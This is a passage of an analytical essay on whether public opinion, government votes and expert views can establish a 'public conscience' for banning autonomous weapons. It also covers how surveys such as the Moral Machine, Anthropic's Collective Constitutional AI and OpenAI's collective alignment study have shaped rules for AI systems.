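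## Governments, experts and public deliberation as evidence

Besides polls, Human Rights Watch cites the positions of governments as evidence of public conscience. It relies on a 2000 article by Theodor Meron, who later presided over the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Meron held that the opinions of governments and of the people they govern both count. Governments make international law, but public opinion influences what law they are willing to make. Except in extreme cases, however, he thought the principles of humanity and public conscience could not outlaw a weapon by themselves, especially if states dispute its legality. States dispute the legality of autonomous weapons, so his article supports Human Rights Watch's choice of evidence more than its conclusion about those weapons.

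### Votes at the United Nations

Government positions are the nearest counterpart to the state laws that the US Supreme Court counts. All 193 UN members can vote in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The committee has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* reports the 2023 vote. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organizations, reports the 2024 vote in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and the 2025 vote in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Mexican newspaper Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports the vote of October 29, 2026.

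| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | That the Secretary-General collect views on the weapons |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completing the elements of an agreement |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiating rules on the weapons |

Support did not grow over these four years, but the requests became more demanding, so agreement may have deepened. The full Assembly also votes on each resolution, some weeks after the committee. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records 166 states in favor that December, and *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a forum post, gives 152 for 2023. By these figures support rose by 14 states, but in the committee votes for the same two years it fell by three. Much of the difference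 probably depends on which delegations were present. The post names five states, including Botswana and Grenada, whose votes raised the 2024 total from 161 in committee to 166 in the full Assembly.

The votes of individual states changed too. India opposed the resolution in 2023 but was not among the five opponents in 2026. The United States neither opposed it nor abstained in 2023, but voted against it in 2026, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. A new president had taken office in between, which is a more likely explanation than a change in Americans' moral views, since more Americans opposed developing the weapons than favored it in a 2025 Gallup poll. Russia's votes are an even worse guide to public opinion. Its government opposed the resolution in both years, although most Russians in a 2017 Ipsos poll were against the weapons.

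### What a vote for talks proves

The 163 states that voted yes in 2026 make up 84% of the UN's members. That is a far larger share than the 60% of American states that Justice Stevens counted in *Atkins v. Virginia* as barring the kind of execution at issue, but the UN resolutions do not bar anything. In 2025 the General Assembly called on states to work toward completing the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". A government could support that while intending to argue for a weak agreement, or while building the weapons.

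A national ban is a closer counterpart to a state law than a treaty is, but even governments that campaign for a treaty hesitate to pass one. On November 30, 2026, the foreign affairs committee of Austria's parliament unanimously backed a binding international ban on autonomous weapons without human control over critical functions. According to OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026), the Greens also wanted a national law, arguing that Austria needed one to be credible abroad. Gudrun Kugler of the governing People's Party said that the parties agreed on nearly everything but that there were concerns about Austria acting alone. That concern is understandable, because a country that gives up a weapon alone may weaken its defenses without making anyone else safer. Alabama's legislators take no comparable risk when they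 change a punishment. The lack of national bans is therefore weaker evidence of moral acceptance than a state's failure to ban a punishment.

The reasons behind a yes vote also matter. States that supported the 2025 resolution expressed concern about an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. A government could share these worries without thinking it wrong in itself for a machine to kill. Explanations of votes can be more informative. In 2023 Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. That is a moral position of the kind Carpenter looked for when she asked Americans to explain their answers.

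Abstentions are harder to interpret. China abstained in 2023 and 2026, but says it favors a binding agreement "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that this ambiguity was calculated.

The International Court of Justice considered a similar set of votes in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Many General Assembly resolutions had condemned those weapons, but substantial numbers of states had voted against the resolutions or abstained. The court found that the resolutions showed deep concern but did not establish a rule of customary law. The votes on autonomous weapons are less divided, but states' request to negotiate rules suggests that they do not think adequate rules exist yet. This would defeat an argument from custom. It matters less under the broad reading of the Martens Clause, which does not depend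 on custom.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. A group of government experts adopted its final report on September 4, 2026, as its chair told a United Nations meeting. By August, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). That is less than half the number that voted yes in New York. But making such a declaration takes some initiative, so the governments that didn't make one were not necessarily opposed.

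The convention's review conference ran in Geneva from November 16 to the early hours of November 21, 2026, and ended without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes how the proposed text changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates for new rules, so he judges the two governments as an opponent, but his account of the drafts is detailed. At the start of the week, a clear majority favored negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Ninety minutes later, the delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed "prohibitions and restrictions".

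The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding agreement, which the UN Secretary-General had wanted them to conclude by the end of 2026.

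This outcome is poor evidence of a shared moral standard, because it shows mainly what the most reluctant government would accept. One state in Geneva could have stopped the other 127, whereas the Court in *Atkins* found a consensus even though 20 states still allowed the executions. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries backed regulation. The Geneva text understates how many governments want binding rules, but the votes in New York probably overstate governments' commitment, since voting yes has few consequences for them.

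Other governments besides Russia and the United States were reluctant. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying a report by The Guardian, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the developers of AI weapons that preferred a non-binding agreement. A month earlier, France had joined 50 countries in calling human control over the use of force "urgent". The two positions are compatible, because a government can think a practice is wrong and still not want a law against it, as some respondents in the *Atkins* polls seem to have done.

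### Which governments should count

If states that develop autonomous weapons count for more than others, the case that a consensus exists becomes much weaker. Customary law offers some support for giving them more weight. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), the International Court of Justice looked for widespread practice that included the states whose interests a rule specially affected. States that develop the weapons can also claim to know more about them, and a ban they did not join would have little effect on the battlefield.

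Giving more weight to states that develop autonomous weapons resembles Justice Scalia's argument for counting only the states with a death penalty. A state that could never afford such a weapon gives up nothing by condemning it, so its vote may reflect convenience. But a developer's vote may too, since the weapon could give it an advantage. The people these weapons might kill are also specially affected, and many of them live in countries that build none. It is probably best to give extra weight to votes that go against a state's interest. A major developer's support for a ban would then be strong evidence of a moral standard, while its opposition would be weak evidence that no such standard exists. Justice Stevens reasoned similarly about legislators who passed laws protecting unpopular prisoners. A state's interest is not always obvious, though, because a country with advanced weapons may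 want a ban to keep its rivals from catching up.

Counting each state equally misrepresents public opinion far more at the UN than in America, because India has more than 100,000 times as many people as Tuvalu. In 2023 the 13 states that opposed the resolution or abstained made up 7% of the UN's members but had about two-fifths of the world's people, mostly in India and China.

Scalia defended equal counting by arguing that the Court should look for agreement among sovereign states. That defense suits the UN better than the Eighth Amendment, because UN members really are independent and make international law by agreeing with one another. But it doesn't explain why their agreement should reveal the public's conscience. Chief Justice Rehnquist trusted legislation because voters choose the people who write it, but many governments at the UN, including some that voted yes, have never won a free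 election. Their votes show what their leaders want, and an accurate poll would be better evidence of what their people believe. Meron's view that both governments and the governed count makes the most sense as a response to this problem, since each kind of evidence can expose weaknesses in the other. However, he gave no rule for cases where they conflict, as they seem to in Russia.

### Scientists, religious leaders and military lawyers

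Human Rights Watch gives experts more weight than polls. In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They argued mainly that an arms race would make the weapons cheap and put them in the hands of terrorists and dictators. Researchers are well placed to predict how cheap a weapon could become, but their knowledge of robotics gives them no special authority on whether a machine's decision to kill is wrong, and most of the letter was not about that question. They also had a professional interest in the ban, since they wrote that they did not want others to tarnish their field and provoke a public backlash against AI.

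More than 160 religious leaders and organizations signed a 2014 declaration that called robotic warfare an affront to human dignity, and Pope Leo XIV has urged governments to act quickly, as Africanews reports. Their followers may not share this reasoning. In Rosendorf and colleagues' experiment, Americans' attitudes depended more clearly on whether the weapons made errors than on concern for dignity. Scalia complained in *Atkins* that the Catholic bishops did not represent even Catholics. That complaint matters less if public conscience means considered moral judgment rather than common opinion, but then the leaders' reasons are the evidence, and the number of their followers adds nothing to it.

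Some military lawyers have reached the opposite conclusion. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in "Out of the Loop" (2013) that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, because existing rules already govern how commanders may use them. Both taught at the US Naval War College, and Thurnher was an army officer, so Sparrow's warning about experts fits them well. On the ICRC blog, he writes that people with a plausible claim to expertise on new weapons tend to be citizens of the powerful states developing them, and are often close to the military. He thinks both facts reduce the moral authority of these experts as a group.

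The warning is a good reason not to settle the question by counting experts, but it does not refute any expert's argument. Schmitt and Thurnher could be right about the law regardless of who employs them. Opponents of the weapons have commitments too. Sparrow was a founding member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and Nakamitsu, who called it "morally repugnant" for machines to decide to take a life, works for an organization whose head wants a ban. Consulting the country's "ethical leaders", as Judge Frank wished to do in *Repouille*, would have raised the same difficulty, because whoever chooses the leaders strongly influences the answer.

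### Sparrow's case for deliberation

Sparrow has four objections to using polls to find the public conscience:

1. The relevant public is the whole world, and nobody has a reliable way to find out what most of its people think.
2. Answers change with the wording of the question.
3. Too few people know enough about autonomous weapons for their answers to have moral weight.
4. Opinion can change quickly, which would leave the content of the law uncertain.

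The first objection is partly out of date. Gallup surveys people in more than 140 countries for its World Poll, though respondents in a dictatorship may be afraid to answer honestly about their army. The second is right, as the ARI poll showed, but researchers can measure and report framing effects. The third repeats Justice Marshall's complaint about the death penalty. It was stronger in 2017, when Sparrow could call the weapons mostly hypothetical, than it is now, after years of news about drones in Ukraine. The last objection is the most serious for a lawyer, because an army may spend ten years developing a weapon and needs to know whether it will be lawful. A court could require opposition to last for several years before treating it as a standard, but it would be slow to recognize a real change.

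Peter Asaro, another philosopher who opposes the weapons, argued in a 2016 chapter on the Martens Clause that conscience cannot be reduced to opinion. A person can have an opinion about a weapon without asking whether it is right to use it, but an appeal to conscience requires asking. He would look for the public conscience in public discussion, scholarship, art, private reflection and collective action. These sources can show more of people's moral thinking than a questionnaire can, but Asaro offers no way to weigh a protest against a treaty vote. Films about murderous robots may also have created some of the opinions he wants people to examine.

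Sparrow gives a fuller account of how opinion becomes conscience, borrowed from theorists of deliberative democracy, who think that a political decision gains authority from the open debate behind it. In that debate, people have to offer reasons that could persuade others. "It would help my country win" will not persuade the country that would lose, so a speaker has to appeal to something both sides value. This moves people from self-interest toward the common good. The more perspectives the debate includes, the more confident we can be that its conclusion rests on reasons rather than one group's interests.

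This is the basis of his distinction between "the conscience of the public" and "the public conscience". He wants the debate behind the public conscience to take place at many levels and in as broad a community as possible. Courts and universities are part of that debate, so expert opinion often deserves weight, but the wider public has to test experts' conclusions. Sparrow has argued elsewhere that autonomous weapons could start wars by accident and would violate combatants' rights. He describes any one person's arguments as a small contribution, though, and does not claim that the debate has already led to the weapons' condemnation.

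### Who decides when deliberation has ended

His proposal explains why a majority's first reaction should not become law, but two of his objections to polls also apply to it. Nobody has a reliable way to hold a debate among eight billion people. In 2021, a Global Assembly on climate change tried something close to it with 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world. Even if they had been a perfect random sample, the margin of error would have been about ten percentage points. The conclusions of a debate can also change if a new argument or a new war reopens it.

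The Geneva talks show how far actual debate can be from Sparrow's ideal. The delegates met in private on the final days, and Egypt's delegation angrily protested the exclusion of several states outside the convention. Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, so even arguments that persuaded him could not have changed his vote. A deliberative poll avoids this problem because its participants speak for themselves, but it is only a small part of the worldwide debate that Sparrow describes.

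Sparrow also does not explain who would declare the debate over. A judge can close the evidence in a trial, and a parliament can call a vote, but nobody has this authority over world opinion. If public conscience forbids nothing until the debate ends, a state that wants no rule can block one by prolonging the debate. The United States proposed a five-year process in October 2026, while the ICRC and campaigners asked for one year. Sparrow could answer that the public conscience is whatever the best available debate supports when someone has to make a decision. This would let a government lawyer reach a conclusion during a weapons review, but the lawyer would be judging the quality of the debate while working for a government that wants the weapon.

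Informed people may also keep disagreeing in good faith. One person may think that a machine must never decide to kill, and another that a machine is the more humane choice if it spares more civilians. A lawyer could conclude that the public conscience then dictates nothing. That reading fits the word "dictates", but it lets a stubborn minority prevent any finding. Following the majority would avoid this problem but would mean counting opinions again, which Sparrow wanted to replace. A judge who decided which side had the better reasons would be using independent judgment, and the Martens Clause does not give anyone that task.

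Deliberation might still produce agreement on a narrower rule. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, ban those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. Few governments would openly defend an unpredictable weapon, so agreement on the first ban is plausible. But the law of war already forbids attacks whose effects an army cannot limit, so the Martens Clause would add little to that ban. The clause would matter more for predictable weapons that target people, where disagreement is much deeper.

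## Surveys used to set rules for other AI systems

Researchers and companies have asked the public how self-driving cars and chatbots should behave, and some have tried to turn the answers into rules, although no treaty requires the makers of these systems to follow the public conscience.

### The Moral Machine

The largest of these surveys concerned self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported the choices people made on a website the researchers opened in June 2016. In each session, a visitor saw 13 dilemmas in which a car's brakes had failed, and decided whether it should stay on course or swerve, knowing who would die either way. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of characters in each group, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They gathered almost 40 million decisions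 from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Since several factors changed at once, the researchers had to isolate the effect of each. They took the probability that visitors spared characters with one feature, such as youth, and subtracted the probability for characters with the opposite feature, averaging over everything else in the scene. For age the difference was 0.49, so visitors spared the young in about three out of four choices between young and old. Visitors also strongly preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people.

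Chance error is negligible with so many decisions, but the visitors selected themselves, which is a bigger weakness. Fewer than a quarter answered the optional questions about their age, income, politics and religion, so little is known about the rest. Awad and colleagues think the sample may resemble internet users who are interested in driverless cars, and they warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive.

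"The Moral Machine Experiment" also compared 130 countries, some with barely 100 respondents, and found three groups with different preferences. The preference for saving the young was weakest in an Eastern group that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, stronger in a Western group of North American and many European countries, and strongest in a Southern group made up largely of Latin American countries. These groups roughly match known cultural regions, which is some evidence that the differences are real, but it doesn't show that the figures for any one country are accurate.

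In countries with more economic inequality, visitors were more likely to save people of higher status. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may influence people's moral preferences. If so, a car that followed this preference would reproduce the inequality that helped create it, and Dworkin would probably not have counted the preference as a moral position.

Awad and colleagues do not say that policymakers must do what the public wants. One of their main reasons for surveying people is that they may refuse to buy self-driving cars or tolerate them on the roads if they dislike the rules. In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), the philosopher John Harris accused Awad and colleagues of treating citizens' agreement as a moral license to program cars accordingly. Harris overlooks their caveats, but they do call the three strongest preferences "building blocks" for machine ethics, which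 goes beyond predicting what customers will accept.

### The German rule against choosing between victims

In 2017, an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport minister published rules for automated driving. Rule 7 gives human life priority over animal life, as most visitors to the Moral Machine did. Rule 9 forbids any distinction between potential victims based on personal features such as age. According to Awad and colleagues, the rule leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

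Rule 9 therefore excludes one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data, along with the weaker ones about sex, fitness and status. The commission did not consider these results, which came out a year later. The rule reflects a principle of German constitutional law that every person has equal dignity. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because it treated the passengers as mere objects for saving others. Neither this reasoning nor Chaskalson's in *Makwanyane* requires a survey of public opinion.

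Awad and colleagues accept that officials may depart from public opinion here. But they warn that officials would have to explain why children get no special protection, and would face a strong backlash when a car sacrificed a child.

This warning assumes that people want cars to choose by age, which is doubtful. Visitors to the Moral Machine could ignore age by always keeping the car on course, but they had no option to have the car treat everyone equally. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered that option in experiments published in *Nature* in 2020, and most people chose it, for age as well as for sex and status. The conflict between the German rule and public opinion may therefore come largely from the choices the Moral Machine offered. Awad and colleagues could still be right about the backlash, because a person can endorse equal treatment in general and still be outraged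 when a particular child dies.

### Testing preferences against ethical theory

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and Controversial Novel Technologies* (2021), Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane use the Moral Machine to argue that officials should neither turn the public preferences it recorded directly into policy nor ignore them.

Their proposal adapts reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. A person using it compares judgments about particular cases with general principles and revises both until they fit. In the collective version, surveys supply many of the judgments, and officials look for coherence among public attitudes, public behavior and competing ethical principles. They give public attitudes little weight where there is an ethical consensus, but much more where reasonable people disagree.

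Under this method, the preference for executives over homeless people would fail no matter how many people shared it, because no major ethical theory holds that a person's life matters more if they have a better job. The preference for saving more lives would pass, because utilitarians and many of their opponents support it. Preferences about age are harder to judge. Some philosophers think a child's death is worse because the child loses more years or has had less of a life, while others think every life has an equal claim to rescue. This looks like reasonable disagreement, so the public's preference would count heavily, and officials could adopt a rule that Germany forbids.

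The proposal gives officials a principled way to reject some popular views without dismissing all of them. Dworkin also required more than popularity, but he examined the reasons people gave, whereas this method mainly tests whether a preference fits ethical principles. A preference could pass because a philosopher can defend it, even if most people hold it out of prejudice.

Critics can also object that somebody has to choose the theories and decide which disagreements are reasonable. A committee of utilitarians and a committee of Kantians could start from the same survey and reach different rules. Publishing the reasoning would let outsiders see where the committee's views influenced the rules, but it would not remove that influence.

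Ely's objection to letting majorities define rights is more serious here, because the method gives public opinion the most weight on contested questions. If a majority prefers that a car kill the old, disagreement among philosophers does little to protect an elderly pedestrian. Savulescu and his colleagues could answer that officials must settle contested questions, and that officials' own opinions have no better claim to decide them. That answer is good for many policies but weaker if equal treatment is a right.

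The method also depends on good data. If Bigman and Gray are right, officials who started with the Moral Machine figures would be looking for principles to fit a preference that most people do not hold when they can choose to treat everyone equally.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Chatbot developers have gone further than the Moral Machine researchers by building public input into their rules. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a written principle, and these choices guide the training of another model. Anthropic's employees chose the original list of principles, which the company calls a constitution.

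In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that runs public consultations on technology, recruited about 1,000 American adults to write an alternative. The method suits public input because people can understand and steer a model through written principles, as the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* explains. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the process in detail:

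1. Participants used an online platform called Polis to vote on proposed rules and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
2. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that it judged hateful, irrelevant, duplicate, technically infeasible or otherwise unsuitable, and 275 remained.
3. The researchers kept statements with enough support in both of the opinion groups that the Polis software had identified, and combined those that expressed similar ideas.
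4. They rewrote the results as instructions for training. "The AI should not do X" became "Choose the response that least does X", for example.

The company wanted a representative sample, but it invited only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. In pilots without this filter, some people had submitted nonsense. The result reflects, at best, the views of Americans who were already following the subject. There were also few votes per statement, at most about 139 on average for the 275 statements that survived. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight points, and the margin would be wider within each opinion group.

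Some statements, such as "AI should not give advice", failed because few people agreed with them. Others divided the two groups, including one that AI should put the common good before individual rights and another that was roughly the reverse. Neither became a principle. Requiring agreement across groups is stricter than requiring a simple majority, and closer to the ordinary meaning of consensus. But it means the public constitution does not cover some of the questions where people disagree most, so the model's behavior on those questions depends on the rest of its training.

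Anthropic openly acknowledges that it influenced the result. For instance, moderators removed a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI, although it expressed a moral view, if an unappealing one. The researchers also doubted whether they should have merged duplicates, since keeping them might have better preserved the majority's views.

The public constitution shared about half of its concepts and values with Anthropic's own, and put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. People who used the models found no significant difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, though the one trained on the public constitution showed less stereotyping on all nine social dimensions tested. The models may have differed so little because the wording of a constitution matters less than one would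 expect. Another possible reason is that Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts, which it suspects was a mistake because some of them had little to do with the public's principles.

Anthropic, rather than the public, decided what to do next, and it kept using a constitution for Claude that its staff had put together. In 2024 it added a principle from the project about respecting disability rights.

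### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI asked the public about its existing Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person looked at between five and 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec itself.

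An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The model had already been trained on human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the text of the Model Spec.

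Researchers turned disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the participants' explanations. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to accept. The company says it was less likely to accept changes to higher-level rules, so the public had less influence over the rules that override the others. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

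OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the project, lists some outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. The refusal was reasonable, because someone judging a single answer sees one user getting help with one message and has no reason to think about what happens when a campaign sends a different message to every voter.

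A large share of participants also supported letting adults generate erotica. OpenAI had no objection in principle but delayed this until it had better safeguards. By October 2025 it had announced that it would allow erotic content, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision, saying the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). OpenAI dropped the plan in March 2026. One academic told Axios, in *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), that he saw this first as "a pure business decision", while an analyst pointed to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health.

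The survey was therefore compatible with delaying, announcing or abandoning the feature. It could hardly have settled the matter because participants, as OpenAI concedes, judged erotica without considering children's safety or users' emotional reliance on chatbots. Public pressure may have had more effect than the survey, but the people who apply it are not a representative sample either.

OpenAI has since used the same study to examine why people preferred some answers. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts. In one prompt, an imaginary manager asked how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Participants favored "a clear moral objection" to discrimination, but also a neutral tone that did not scold the user. The researchers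 made a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. The list for the manager's prompt included a warning about legal risks, a challenge to sexist stereotypes and the business case for hiring women, but not the explicit moral objection.

The way the researchers combined ratings also mattered. In the full version, they multiplied a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it:

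weight = average rating × n^(1/4)

If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2, or 10. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 has the same weight, although nobody else saw it. Another formula would produce a different public preference from the same answers. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. They offer the data for studying disagreement, without claiming that any model must satisfy the criteria.

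In a follow-up with 982 people, the resulting scores matched the crowd's combined ranking of two answers about 75% of the time, but one person's choice only a little over 60% of the time. A rule that suits the crowd as a whole may therefore suit many of its members poorly.

In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in this kind of public input. Since 2023 it had funded ten outside teams to develop methods for gathering such input, and many of them found that public opinion changes frequently, according to The Decoder. A company that wanted its rules to follow opinion would have to keep asking the public and decide whether each change was a new moral standard or a reaction to the news.

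### American polls in autumn 2026

General polls about regulating AI find larger majorities than the polls on military AI, but they are harder to turn into rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September 2026 YouGov survey in which most Americans wanted to slow AI's development without stopping it. Most also thought the country must develop AI faster than China. In an Associated Press-NORC poll from the same month, reported by Boston 25 News, 64% said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and just under half said the same about competing with China.

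These figures imply that at least about a quarter of adults rated both control and competition as highly important. A person can consistently want both, but a rule may have to sacrifice one for the other. The government could require a license to train powerful models, require outside tests before companies release them, or seek an agreement with China to slow down together. Each might count as keeping AI under human control, but the polls don't show that the same people would support all three.

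Quinnipiac University asked a more useful question in its September poll because it included a trade-off. In response, 86% said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. However, the question did not mention China or specify who would write the standards and what would happen to a company that failed them. In the same poll, 91% called it important to establish "guardrails". That exceeds the 83% in the Newsweek poll from *Atkins*, but people can agree on guardrails without agreeing to prohibit anything in particular.

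The polls also differ on how many people want to stop AI. CBS reports that very few want to stop it completely, while 30% in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down. These results may be compatible, since temporarily halting some systems is much less drastic than ending AI altogether. But a legislator could cite the CBS poll to argue that very few people want a pause, or the Quinnipiac poll to argue that almost a third of the country does.

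There is also no agreement on who should make the rules. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a reason not to leave the rules to company surveys. But about four in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll trusted neither major party on AI, and CBS found that people wanted companies and the government to share responsibility.

### Which of these rules have legal force

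Only one of these rules, the German ban on choosing between victims, is law, and it does not rest on a survey. The ethics commission's report was advisory, but in 2021 Germany's parliament wrote the principle into the Road Traffic Act. The act requires accident-avoidance systems in autonomous vehicles to give human life the highest priority, and forbids them to weigh lives by personal characteristics when danger to someone's life is unavoidable.

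Neither the Moral Machine results nor the method that Savulescu and his colleagues propose is binding on any government or manufacturer. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are company documents, which the companies can revise without asking the public again. A company that misled customers about its rules might break consumer protection law, but a court would then be enforcing the company's own statements, whether or not the public had approved of them.

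The 2026 polls have no legal force either, though they may influence elections and legislation. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. The 64% who think development is too fast can vote for candidates who disagree with him, but they cannot ask a court to slow development because of a poll.
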